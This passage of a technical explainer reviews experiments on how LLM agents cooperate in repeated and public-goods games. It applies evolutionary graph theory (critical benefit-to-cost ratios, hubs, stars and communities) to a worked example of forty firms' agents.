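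The models responded to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the model gave, while risk explained at most 5%. GPT cut its contribution to 10.5 units when placed with five copies of the overgenerous Grok. The agents are not best responders. They seem to follow a default that partners can shift somewhat and one sentence from the operator can shift a lot.

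An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), gives a different impression. It reports seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most had 24 agents, including language models and simple programs such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The prompt gave models the goal of maximising their total score and the chance that a match would end after each round.

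| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected almost every time and GPT became even more cooperative. After each of five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of agents using each strategy by the square of that strategy's relative score, then rounded the results to keep the population at 24. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16 and GPT disappeared by the third phase. In the 25% tournament, the mix of strategies didn't change.

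Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason strategically, though they ran each tournament only once. Gemini's reaction to shorter matches supports their conclusion, but GPT-4o mini's doesn't. Their results may differ from the 2026 study's partly because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is far more familiar from textbooks than a ten-round game with a shared pool. Both studies show that models from different companies can react in opposite ways to the same incentive, so an analyst can't assume one update rule for every agent in a mixed network.

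### What happens when researchers select the winners

In other experiments, researchers replace unsuccessful language-model strategies with successful ones to see which spread. The results therefore don't show that agents copy successful partners on their own.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They turned the strategies into programs, 25 for each combination of attitude and prompt style. Each of twelve players then played 1,000 rounds against every other player. The researchers replaced a random player with a copy of one chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and repeated this until all the players had the same attitude.

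This is birth-death updating in a well-mixed population, where unconditional cooperators have no chance of being favoured. Yet aggression usually lost when the population started with four players of each attitude. With the basic prompt, it took over in 14% of 100 runs for ChatGPT and 4% for Claude, compared with one third expected by chance. When eight of the twelve players started aggressive, it took over in 66% of runs for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude, compared with 67% expected by chance.

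The cooperative and neutral strategies did well because most of them were versions of tit for tat. They earned close to 3 points per round with each other, and an aggressive player couldn't exploit them for long. This protection weakened when Willis and colleagues gave each action a 10% chance of flipping. Aggressive strategies then took over more often in most settings, up to 37% of the time from an equal start. The researchers suggest that occasional deliberate defections can pass as accidents.

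Vallinder and Hughes studied cooperation between strangers by having twelve copies of a model play a donor game, in which one agent gave up some units and its partner received twice as many. No two agents met twice in a generation, but donors could see what the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, and what up to two earlier agents in the chain of past partners had given. After each generation, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own modified versions.

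Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving must exceed a threshold for cooperation to grow, though five runs can't establish this.

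Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation among Claude agents. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model makes every strategy it rewrites more generous, cooperation will grow even when generosity gives agents no advantage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) controls for this with a neutral condition, in which agents pass on strategies without selection. An operator who uses a language model to rewrite agents' prompts needs the same comparison, because the model's own tendencies steadily introduce new strategies, which the standard copying rules don't account for.

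Population size can also change which model selection favours. Huynh and colleagues simulated Fermi copying (β = 1) among five models, using the payoffs they had measured. In a population of six, which formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever gives least in a group always earns the most. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which gives exactly the equal share. The favoured model changed once the population reached seven or eight.

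Owners who compare their agent only with the few others in the same joint task may copy a free rider whose success depends on their own agents' contributions. This result depends on the rule for changing strategy, since Huynh and colleagues found that the winners were not stable under weak selection.

### When agents remember their partners

Tit for tat did well without any network in Willis and colleagues' experiment, and it could also do well in a deployment. In the network models, an agent takes the same action towards all its neighbours and doesn't react to what any one of them did. But an agent that can look up its history with each partner is playing a repeated game and can use direct reciprocity. It can take as much care with a carrier as that carrier took with it, and the threat of carelessness in return can make care worthwhile for both.

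Suppose a partner stays careful until it notices carelessness, and is careless from then on. In the donation game, an agent does better by staying careful if the chance of another exchange with that partner is above c/b. For the careful check, c/b is one third, which corresponds to an average of 1.5 exchanges per partnership. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of partners. The forty firms, with four partners each and b/c = 3, fall short of the ratio that death-birth updating requires, but they easily meet this condition if they trade every week.

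With the payoffs in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the same calculation requires at least a 50% chance of another round. This threat was therefore strong enough when the match had a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, but too weak at 75%, the only condition in which Gemini stopped cooperating.

Reciprocity needs agents to notice carelessness, however. In the earlier estimate, a careless check leads to a faulty delivery only once in fifty exchanges, and the partner may see nothing wrong the other forty-nine times. An agent then risks little by being careless. If q is the chance that a partner notices a careless check, the partnership has to last more than

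1 + c/(q(b − c))

exchanges on average. That is 1.5 when partners notice every time, but 26 when they notice one careless check in fifty. If spot checks exposed one in five, 3.5 exchanges would be enough, although someone would have to pay for them.

Agents that rarely meet the same partner can use reputation instead, as they did in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. Helping only those who have helped others can keep free riders from spreading if qb > c, where q is now the chance of knowing the other agent's record. For the careful check, agents would need to know the record more than a third of the time. But agents that help everyone, including free riders, can undermine this strategy, because they do as well as selective helpers until free riders return. When donors in the experiment could see only one earlier action instead of three, cooperation increased less with Claude and not at all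 with Gemini.

A model that has the history may not use it well. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in repeated games, including 30-round matches against generous and exploitative programs. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often let partners exploit them without retaliating. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to choose the immediate payoff. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more reciprocal.

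Reciprocity could also explain cooperation on a fixed network, because fixed links bring the same partners together repeatedly. If the forty agents keep a record of each partner, they might continue to cooperate even if no owner ever copied another's settings. The analyst should therefore check what each agent can see of its past exchanges before attributing the cooperation to the network's structure.

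## Compute the benefit-to-cost ratio the graph requires

Once the analyst knows the links, the payoffs and a likely update rule, the next step is to find the critical ratio, (b/c)*, which is the benefit-to-cost ratio a careful check must exceed before the graph favours it. This ratio can be calculated exactly for any graph if agents follow death-birth updating and payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied.

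### The simple rule

The rule that b/c must exceed k on a large regular graph comes from a 2006 paper by Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak. They suggested that the average degree could replace k on other graphs. But in their own simulations of scale-free networks, cooperators took over less often than this predicted, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (2013). An analyst with an irregular deployment graph needs a more accurate method, such as the exact formula in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016). The main version of the formula averages each agent's payoff over its links.

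### Competitors are two steps away

Under death-birth updating, agents compete only when one of their neighbours gives up its strategy. For example, when a wholesaler's agent is about to take a new strategy, its suppliers' agents compete to provide it. These agents are two steps from each other, through the wholesaler's agent. A cooperator therefore has to earn more than a typical agent two steps away, whose help comes from agents three steps from the cooperator.

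Let T be the expected time until one strategy has taken over, and let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the expected times during which agents one, two and three steps apart have different strategies. Selection favours cooperation if

b(T − t₁) − cT > b(T − t₃) − c(T − t₂).

The left side is for the cooperator, which always pays c and receives b from a neighbour for as long as that neighbour cooperates too. The right side is for the competitor, which pays c only while it cooperates and receives b only while its own neighbour does. T cancels out, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, the critical ratio is

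(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

### Calculating the times

Because selection is weak, we can calculate the three times as if payoffs had no influence and agents copied their neighbours at random. Each agent got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. This history, traced backwards, is a random walk on the graph. Two agents have the same strategy if their walks have met at a common source, so we need to calculate how long two random walkers take to meet.

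1. Let p_ij be the probability that a walker at agent i steps to agent j. Without weights on the links, this is 1 divided by i's degree for each neighbour, and 0 for everyone else.
2. Let τ_ij be the expected meeting time of walkers that start at i and j. It is 0 if i and j are the same agent. Otherwise, one of the two walkers, picked by a coin toss, takes a step, so τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_m (p_im τ_mj + p_jm τ_im). Solve these equations for all pairs together.
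3. Pick a starting agent with probability proportional to its degree, take n random steps, and look up the meeting time between the start and the end of the walk. The average over all such walks is t_n.
4. Divide t₂ by t₃ − t₁.

Take four firms in a chain, 1–2–3–4, in which neighbours check each other's shipments. For agents 1 and 2, there is a one-half chance that agent 1's walker moves, and it can only go to agent 2, so the walkers meet. Otherwise agent 2's walker moves to 1 or 3 with equal probability. This gives τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4. Solving all the equations gives:

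| Pair | Expected meeting time |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.29 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 4.57 |
| 1 and 4 | 5.57 |

The averages are t₁ = 2.52, t₂ = 1.52 and t₃ = 2.90. t₂ is the smallest because many two-step walks end where they began, where the meeting time is zero. The critical ratio is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 1.52/0.38 = 4, although the average degree is only 1.5. The careful check has b/c = 3, which is below the ratio this chain requires.

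Forty agents give 780 equations, which a computer solves almost instantly. Allen and colleagues needed 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop for a graph of 1,000 agents with four links each.

### More partners raise the requirement

On a regular graph of N agents, t₁ is N − 1, t₂ is N − 2 and t₃ is N + N/k − 3, as Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, write them out. The critical ratio is therefore

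(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For very large N this becomes the simple rule, but small populations need more:

| Partners per agent | 100 agents | 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 19 |
| 20 | 32.7 | No benefit is enough |
| 50 | No benefit is enough | – |

When each agent is linked to half the population, t₃ equals t₁. An agent's partners are then no more likely to share its strategy than its competitors' partners are, so a larger benefit gives cooperators no advantage. With more links, the ratio is negative, reaching −99 on a complete graph of 100 agents. A negative ratio means selection cannot favour any helpful behaviour but can favour spite, in which an agent lowers its own payoff to harm others.

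With b/c = 3, a network passes the careful check only if each agent has two partners, because three are too many at any population size.

Allen and colleagues let links differ in weight, which determines both how much an exchange counts and how likely the partner is to be copied. Suppose each of the forty firms has four partners and does four times as much business with one of them as with each of the others, and these close partnerships are mutual. The required benefit-to-cost ratio then falls from 4.75 to 2.81, and the careful check meets this lower requirement. Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best with strong ties between pairs, and that the required ratio approaches 1 as each agent's main tie grows stronger.

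Bringing the required benefit-to-cost ratio close to 1 takes very unequal contacts. *The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (2026) studied weighted networks under birth-death updating and found that the ratio between the strongest and weakest contacts must grow as the inverse square or cube of the gap above 1, depending on where new strategies appear. Halving the gap therefore requires the ratio between the strongest and weakest contacts to be four or eight times as large.

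### Stars and joined stars

The star, with one orchestrator connected to many workers, has no finite critical ratio. A walk on a star alternates between the orchestrator and a worker, so walks of one and three steps from the same node end at the same type of node, and t₃ equals t₁.

The same result follows from who competes. A worker can copy only the orchestrator, so competition occurs only when the orchestrator copies a worker. All the workers have the same partner, so they all receive b if the orchestrator cooperates and nothing if it defects. A cooperating worker therefore always earns c less than a defecting one, and under death-birth updating no increase in b can remove this disadvantage.

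Repeated exchanges can sustain cooperation on a star, even though the star structure itself does not promote it. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) let agents on a star play tit for tat and found that selection can favour it over constant defection if b/c is high enough. For the careful check, their condition requires an average of more than two exchanges with a partner between changes of strategy. An orchestrator and workers can therefore sustain cooperation if they keep records of each other.

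Changing a few links can also help. Allen and colleagues call this graph surgery and calculated several cases, all for stars with very many leaves:

| Graph | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| One star | None |
| One star with its leaves linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars, a leaf of one linked to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two stars, linked hub to hub | 2.5 |
| Three stars, every hub linked to every other | 2 |
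| Many stars, every hub linked to every other | Approaches 1.5 |

A link between two hubs gives each hub a neighbor to copy besides its own leaves. When a defecting hub updates its strategy, its defecting leaves earn nothing from one another, while a neighboring cooperating hub earns close to b − c per link from the leaves that have copied it. This makes the cooperating hub slightly more attractive to copy.

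The results also hold for forty firms. Two linked wholesalers with 19 suppliers each need a ratio of 2.59. The five wholesalers with seven suppliers each from the earlier example need 2.54 if every wholesaler is linked to every other. The careful check has a high enough ratio for both networks, and no supplier has to gain a partner. Pairing off workers helps much less. An orchestrator with 38 workers in 19 pairs needs 9.0, above the limit of 8 for very large stars.

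These low ratios depend heavily on death-birth updating, which makes a supplier whose only partner is a wholesaler copy the wholesaler's strategy, even if the wholesaler is doing badly. An operator thinking of linking its hubs should first check that the suppliers do copy their wholesalers.

### What average degree leaves out

Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents, generated by ten methods. The ratio was positive for 71% of them, so on those graphs selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. Every positive ratio was higher than the graph's average degree, and cooperation generally became harder, then impossible, as the average degree rose. The 71% depends on which graphs the researchers generated, so it isn't the chance that a given deployment's graph has a positive ratio.

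Graphs with the same average degree often had very different critical ratios. For example, two large human networks, a social network from the Framingham Heart Study and a network of physicists who wrote papers together, both have an average degree of about 6.5, but the critical ratio is 7.96 for the first and 6.6 for the second. Even a full list of degrees doesn't determine the ratio. Allen and colleagues found graphs of six agents that share the degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 but have different critical ratios.

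The required ratio also depends on the number of agents. A wheel is a star whose leaves also form a ring. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, its required ratio is negative with up to eight agents and positive with more. Results from an eight-agent pilot could therefore be wrong for a larger deployment of the same shape.

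Meng and Masuda looked for the single change to a graph that most helps cooperation. In most cases, removing one link lowered the critical ratio, while adding one tended to raise it. They developed a shortcut that predicts the effect of removing a link fairly well but the effect of adding one poorly. For forty firms with 80 links, the analyst can skip the shortcut and recompute the ratio with each link removed in turn. The joined stars are an exception, since adding one link there makes cooperation possible.

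The analyst should also check whether an agent incurs the cost c separately for each partner. A supplier's agent might verify its stock once and send the same record to all its partners. McAvoy and colleagues compared such arrangements on a network of 379 scientists, with a copying rule that counts an agent's own payoff. The critical ratio was about 7.2 when cooperators incurred a separate cost for each neighbour, and about 0.85 when a single cost gave every neighbour the full benefit. In the second case, verification could spread even if its cost exceeded the benefit to any one partner. But if no ratio is high enough when agents incur c per partner, as on a single star under death-birth updating, no ratio is high enough with a single cost either.

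### Why hubs help in one theory and hurt in another

In the 2005 simulations, Barabási–Albert networks had far more cooperation than regular graphs, but under weak selection they often do worse. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them with random regular graphs and small-world networks, which are mostly local but have a few long-distance links. All the networks had about four links per agent. The Barabási–Albert networks needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio under death-birth updating.

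Allen and colleagues' work suggests a reason. Suppose an agent picks a neighbour at random, and that neighbour does the same. On many large graphs, the critical ratio is close to 1 divided by a weighted average of the chance that the neighbour picks the first agent. On a regular graph this chance is 1/k. For a supplier whose only partner is a wholesaler with twenty links, it is 1/20. Many agents on a network with hubs are in a similar position, so the help they give rarely comes back to them.

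The choice of game doesn't explain the conflict. The critical ratio also gives the highest temptation at which selection favours cooperation over defection in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma:

T < ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1).

For a large regular graph with four links per agent, the limit on T is 5/3. For a network with hubs and a critical ratio of 8, it would be only 9/7. A higher critical ratio always means a lower limit, so the theory ranks the networks in the opposite order from the 2005 simulations, even in the game those simulations used.

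#### Totals and averages

Part of the difference arises because the 2005 simulations added each agent's payoffs, while the main formula averages them. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, explain that averaging in effect gives agents different games depending on their position, because each exchange counts for less at a hub than at a leaf. On a regular graph, the only effect of adding payoffs instead of averaging them is to make selection k times as strong.

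An appendix to Allen and colleagues' paper gives the critical ratio for totals. The calculation is the same except that each agent's weight is the square of its degree, instead of the degree itself, which gives hubs much more influence. Applied to forty firms, the two versions give:

| Graph | (b/c)* with averages | (b/c)* with totals |
|---|---|---|
| Four partners each | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Two linked wholesalers, 19 suppliers each | 2.59 | 1.34 |
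| Five linked wholesalers, seven suppliers each | 2.54 | 2.50 |

Using total payoffs nearly halves the required benefit-to-cost ratio for the two large stars. It makes little difference in the network with five wholesalers, where the hubs are smaller and over a third of their links are to one another.

For hub networks in general, using total payoffs may only remove the disadvantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated that when agents add up payoffs and bear a cost for each neighbour, the critical ratio is about the average degree. A Barabási–Albert network would then need roughly the same ratio as a regular graph, without the large advantage found in 2005. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), more links per agent reduced cooperation when payoffs were totalled but increased it when they were averaged, which narrowed the gap between the two.

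#### Strength of selection

The rest of the difference comes largely from how strongly agents respond to payoffs. Suppose an agent can copy either a cooperating hub with a total payoff of 20 or a defecting leaf with 1.5. If each unit of payoff adds 0.1% to an agent's score, it will copy the hub 50.5% of the time. Under the 2005 rule, the hub would never copy the leaf, and the leaf would copy the hub 62% of the time when it compared their payoffs, so a successful hub is very hard to displace.

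Using total payoffs also makes selection stronger at hubs than elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that selection counts as weak only if every agent's payoff has a small effect, including the best-connected agent's. Allen and colleagues therefore made selection ten times weaker in their simulations with total payoffs than in those with average payoffs. This keeps the formula accurate but removes most of the influence hubs had in the 2005 simulations.

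The copying rule contributes too. Pairwise comparison, which is closer to the 2005 rule, doesn't favour cooperation on regular graphs under weak selection, but McAvoy and colleagues found that it can on some graphs with unequal degrees. With total payoffs, their formula gives a critical ratio of about 3 for a very large star, where death-birth updating never favours cooperation. When agents learn from only some of the partners they play with, *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) finds that spreading the learning links unequally can also lower the critical ratio under weak selection.

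For the forty firms, the right method depends on how owners react to differences in earnings. If owners compare average earnings, and earnings are only one of many reasons for changing an agent's settings, the exact formula for averages is the better guide, and hubs do not guarantee cooperation. If an automated process regularly copies whichever agent earned the most in total, selection is strong and the analyst should simulate it. Between these cases, the formula can tolerate somewhat stronger selection. Allen and colleagues found that the formula remained highly accurate in simulations where cooperating lowered an agent's score by 2.5%.

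### From the threshold to a forecast

A graph can pass the test without producing much cooperation. Suppose there are forty firms, and performing the careful check lowers an agent's score by 2.5%. On a ring, a single careful agent's strategy takes over with a probability of about 3%, and a single careless agent's with about 2%. Chance alone would give 2.5%. On the two joined stars with averaged payoffs, the probabilities are 2.52% and 2.48%.

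If new strategies appear very rarely, the population spends nearly all its time in full cooperation or full defection. McAvoy and colleagues measure cooperation by the share of that time spent in full cooperation, which is the cooperator's takeover probability divided by the sum of the cooperator's and defector's takeover probabilities. This share is about 60% on the ring but only 50.4% on the joined stars, barely above chance. A b/c of 3 exceeds the critical ratio on both graphs, so the critical ratio alone doesn't show this difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues found more generally that selection has a weaker effect when degrees are more unequal.

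Where cooperation starts can matter more than the payoffs do. The usual test places one cooperator at random. If payoffs have no influence, an agent's chance of passing its strategy to everyone is proportional to its degree. On the joined stars, that chance is 26% for a wholesaler and 1.3% for a supplier. Comparing a careful wholesaler's chance with 1/40, the average across all agents, would make care look favoured even if the wholesaler's position were the only cause.

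When there are several initial cooperators, their arrangement matters even on regular graphs. *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (Richter, 2018) found that some arrangements made cooperation easier than the standard condition implies, and others made it harder. An analyst who knows which agents are careful today can instead use the formula in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019), which gives the takeover probability for any starting arrangement.

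New strategies may not be rare in practice, because owners sometimes write their own settings instead of copying a partner's. Allen and colleagues extended their method to cover this case by letting agents choose a strategy at random in some updates. On a very long ring, the critical ratio rises from 2 to 3 when about one update in thirteen is random. The careful check would then lose its advantage even though no link or payoff had changed.

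Raising or lowering the threshold can't account for stronger selection. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, found cases in which cooperation did best under intermediate selection, which left enough randomness for a few cooperators to get established but was strong enough for them to spread. Allen and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can determine which strategy succeeds for every graph and every strength of selection. The analyst therefore has to simulate strong selection on the actual graph, using the firms' current strategies and a range of plausible responses to earnings.

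## Judge what communities do

A deployment can contain groups that are entirely careful next to groups that are entirely careless, and the overall share of careful agents does not show this. To see whether a deployment is likely to split this way, the analyst has to find its communities and examine their internal structure and the links between them.

### Finding the communities

Researchers usually look for the division of a network that has the highest modularity, the measure that Hou and Ji applied to Moltbook. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, did this for two real networks before simulating the Prisoner's Dilemma on them. The formula that Lozano and colleagues use is

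Q = Σ_r (e_rr − a_r²).

Here e_rr is the share of all links that lie inside group r, and a_r is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. If link ends were paired at random, a link would lie inside group r with probability a_r². Q is therefore the sum, over all groups, of the actual share of links inside the group minus the share expected by chance.

Suppose the forty firms have 40 links among the food suppliers, 40 among the carriers and 3 between the two groups. Each group contains 48.2% of the links and half of all link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.482 − 0.25) = 0.46. The maximum for two groups is 0.5.

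The analyst can start with known divisions, such as owner, platform or task group, and calculate Q for each. If two platforms each host half of the suppliers and half of the carriers, about half the links fall inside a platform and Q is close to zero, so the platforms are not communities. A search algorithm can then look for a better division. These algorithms find weakly separated groups even among random links, so the analyst needs to compare the result with results from shuffled versions of the graph.

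### Two networks that respond differently to temptation

The first network that Lozano and colleagues studied consisted of 1,133 people at a Spanish university, linked if each had emailed the other at least once. The second consisted of 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP, linked if they had signed each other's keys to show trust.

Agents played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours, added up their earnings, then simultaneously copied the highest earner nearby. Half started as cooperators. The researchers let each run settle for 750 rounds, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 500, and repeated this 1,000 times for each value of the temptation payoff T.

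On the email network, nearly everyone cooperated when T was just above 1, but only about 15% did when T was close to 2. On the encryption network, the share of cooperators varied by at most 10% across the range of T, except at T = 2.

Differences in degree don't explain why cooperation differed between the email and encryption networks. When the researchers shuffled the links but kept every agent's degree the same, the two networks gave very similar results. Compared with its shuffled version, the real email network had more cooperation at low temptations and less at high ones, while the encryption network showed the reverse.

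The communities differed, however. The email network had many links between communities, and members of the same community had fairly similar numbers of links. The encryption network had few links between communities, and many of its communities had a local hub, an agent with far more links inside the community than the other members.

A local hub can protect its community from outside defectors. Suppose T = 1.5 and a cooperating hub earns 10 from ten cooperating members. One member is also linked to an outside defector that earns 4.5 by exploiting three cooperators. The member sees that the hub earns more and keeps cooperating. In a community where everyone has four links, no cooperator can earn more than 4, so the same member would copy the outsider. The careful check with b = 3 and c = 1 gives the same outcome, because the hub earns 20, the outsider earns 9, and a careful agent with four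 careful partners earns 8.

A defecting hub protects defection in the same way. Suppose every member of the hub's community defects, and one of them is linked to an outside cooperator that earns 3 from its own community. That member copies the outsider and starts to cooperate. It then earns only 1, while the hub earns 1.5 by exploiting it, so the hub and its other members have no reason to change.

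#### The test on synthetic networks

To test their explanation, Lozano and colleagues built networks of 10,000 agents in 75 communities of similar size. They used Barabási–Albert networks for communities with local hubs and random graphs for communities without them. They then added either few or many random links between the communities.

| | Few links between communities | Many links between communities |
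|---|---|---|
| Local hubs | About half the agents cooperate at every temptation | Cooperation is high and withstands temptation well |
| No local hubs | Cooperation peaks at a lower level and falls sharply | Cooperation falls steeply, as on the email network |

Local hubs did the most to keep cooperation from varying with the temptation to defect, while links between communities raised its level the most. The synthetic networks had different degrees and clustering from the real ones, which strengthens the case that the communities caused the pattern.

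But in the network with local hubs and few links between communities, the final share of cooperators was close to the starting share of one half. Many communities may have kept the strategy that their hub spread at the beginning. If so, defection was as stable as cooperation. Lozano and colleagues expect a network organised this way always to contain some defectors.

The researchers repeated the simulations with the copying rule from the 2005 hub studies and got qualitatively the same results, though cooperation fell more abruptly on the email network. They also tested slightly harsher payoffs, but only by raising the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 0.01. On the same scale, a careful agent with a careless partner loses 0.5 compared with mutual carelessness, fifty times the 0.01 they tested. The encryption network's resistance to temptation is therefore weak evidence about the careful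 check.

### Why other studies disagree

*Community structure inhibits cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2014) compared random graphs with a network made of two random graphs joined by a few links, and found that communities usually reduced cooperation. *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (Wu, Rong and Yang, 2014) objects that two joined random graphs are a poor model of a real society. The communities in such a network have no local hubs and few links between them, and Lozano and colleagues also found that cooperation was fragile under this combination of conditions.

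*Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation* supports this explanation. It varied the maximum number of links per agent and found that the effect of communities depended on how unequally the links were distributed among agents.

Wu, Rong and Yang compared a real coauthorship network of 379 scientists with shuffled versions that kept each scientist's degree. Their game was a rescaled donation game, so exploited cooperators lost something. In each round, every agent either copied a neighbour's strategy or kept its own, with probabilities proportional to their scores. The researchers counted how many of 100,000 runs ended with everyone cooperating.

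When payoffs made up the whole score, communities made full cooperation more likely. When payoffs made up only 1% of it, communities had almost no effect if everyone played equally often, and they reduced cooperation if scientists who had published more also played more.

Wu, Rong and Yang attribute the difference to what happens after cooperators fill a community. Under strong selection, the cooperators earn reliably from one another and can resist defectors until they have a chance to spread. Under weak selection, their earnings do little to protect them, and sparse links between communities keep cooperation from spreading.

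Even under strong selection, communities didn't make cooperation succeed at every benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). On the real network, cooperators had only a small chance of taking over when b/c was between about 6 and 12. The careful check, with b/c = 3, was even less favorable to cooperators.

#### More links between communities, or fewer?

Lozano and colleagues found that more links between communities raised cooperation. Chen, Fu and Wang, in *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks*, found the opposite in simulations of 6,000 agents in three scale-free communities. With the total number of links fixed, cooperation was highest when newcomers linked only to members of their own community. Adding links between communities without removing any others also reduced cooperation.

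The links between hubs probably explain much of this. Chen, Fu and Wang started each network by linking every pair of communities through one early member of each, and these members usually became the largest hubs. Cooperation could then spread from hub to hub without any further links. In Lozano and colleagues' sparse networks, random links rarely joined two local hubs, so extra links could increase cooperation more.

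The studies also differed in how agents copied and what the researchers measured:

| Study | Payoffs | Whom an agent copied | Measure of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lozano and colleagues | Weak game, added up | The highest earner nearby | Average share of cooperators |
| Chen and colleagues | Weak game, added up | One random neighbour, if it earned more | Average share of cooperators |
| Wu, Rong and Yang | Donation game, added up | A neighbour or itself, in proportion to score | Share of runs ending in full cooperation |

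All three studies began with cooperators and defectors equally likely, so the starting share does not explain the disagreement, but the choice of measure could. If half the communities always cooperate and half always defect, the average share of cooperators is 50%, but no run ends in full cooperation. This result would look good by the measures used in the first two studies and bad by the one used in the third.

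Agents in these models cannot react differently to different partners. In *Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty*, Gianetto and Heydari (2015) simulated strategies with separate levels of trust, reciprocity and forgiveness on a wide range of networks. Modularity affected cooperation more than any other structural property they tested, and forgiveness was the trait most sensitive to modularity. Communities may therefore matter more among agents that keep records of their partners.

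### Joining groups that fail on their own

Under weak selection, we can use the exact method from the previous section to compare groups before and after they are joined. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) does this with death-birth updating and average payoffs.

Selection cannot favour cooperation in a complete group on its own. Joining two complete groups of n agents with a single link makes cooperation possible, but the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is high, at about n². Placing a broker, an agent that belongs to neither group, between them lowers the ratio to about (2/5)n², and a chain of two brokers lowers it to about 4n.

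These approximations are for large groups. Solving the meeting-time equations for about forty agents gives:

| Arrangement | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| One complete group of 40 | None |
| Two complete groups of 20, joined by one link | 400 |
| Two complete groups of 20, with one broker between them | 167 |
| Two complete groups of 19, with a chain of two brokers between them | 49 |
| Four complete groups of 10, all joined to one broker | 15 |

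Joining groups makes a dramatic difference in theory, but even the best of these arrangements needs five times the ratio of the careful check.

#### Where the improvement comes from

Much of the improvement comes from linking each agent to a smaller share of the population. On a regular graph, the critical ratio depends only on the number of agents and the number of partners each has. A group of twenty firms with ten partners each cannot favour cooperation at all. If two such groups each remove one internal link and connect the freed ends to the other group, every firm still has ten partners, but the population is now forty firms and the critical ratio is 19.

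Forty firms with ten partners each need a ratio of 19 whether or not they form communities. Joining the groups helped because it doubled the population without giving any firm more partners. With four partners per firm, joining two groups of twenty lowers the required ratio from 6 to 4.75, and forming communities again makes no difference.

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, in *Evolution of Cooperation on Large Networks with Community Structure*, derived an approximation for irregular graphs that points the same way:

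(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2s)/(N/k̄ − 2s),

where N is the number of agents, k̄ is the average degree and s is the average squared degree divided by k̄². It closely matched the exact ratio on ten kinds of generated network, including some with communities. Yet it has no term for communities, which affect the result only through the degrees.

The formula also shows that too many links between groups can prevent cooperation. With 100 agents and an 80% chance of a link between any two members of the same group, cooperation needs a ratio of about 200 when there are two very sparsely joined groups and 33 when there are four. It becomes impossible at any ratio once the chance of a link between two agents from different groups reaches about 20% with two groups or 40% with four.

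Cassese reached a similar conclusion for very large graphs made up of communities with few links between them, where nodes in the same community have the same degree but that degree can differ between communities. Under death-birth updating on these graphs, a benefit-to-cost ratio above the average degree of the whole graph is enough to favor cooperation.
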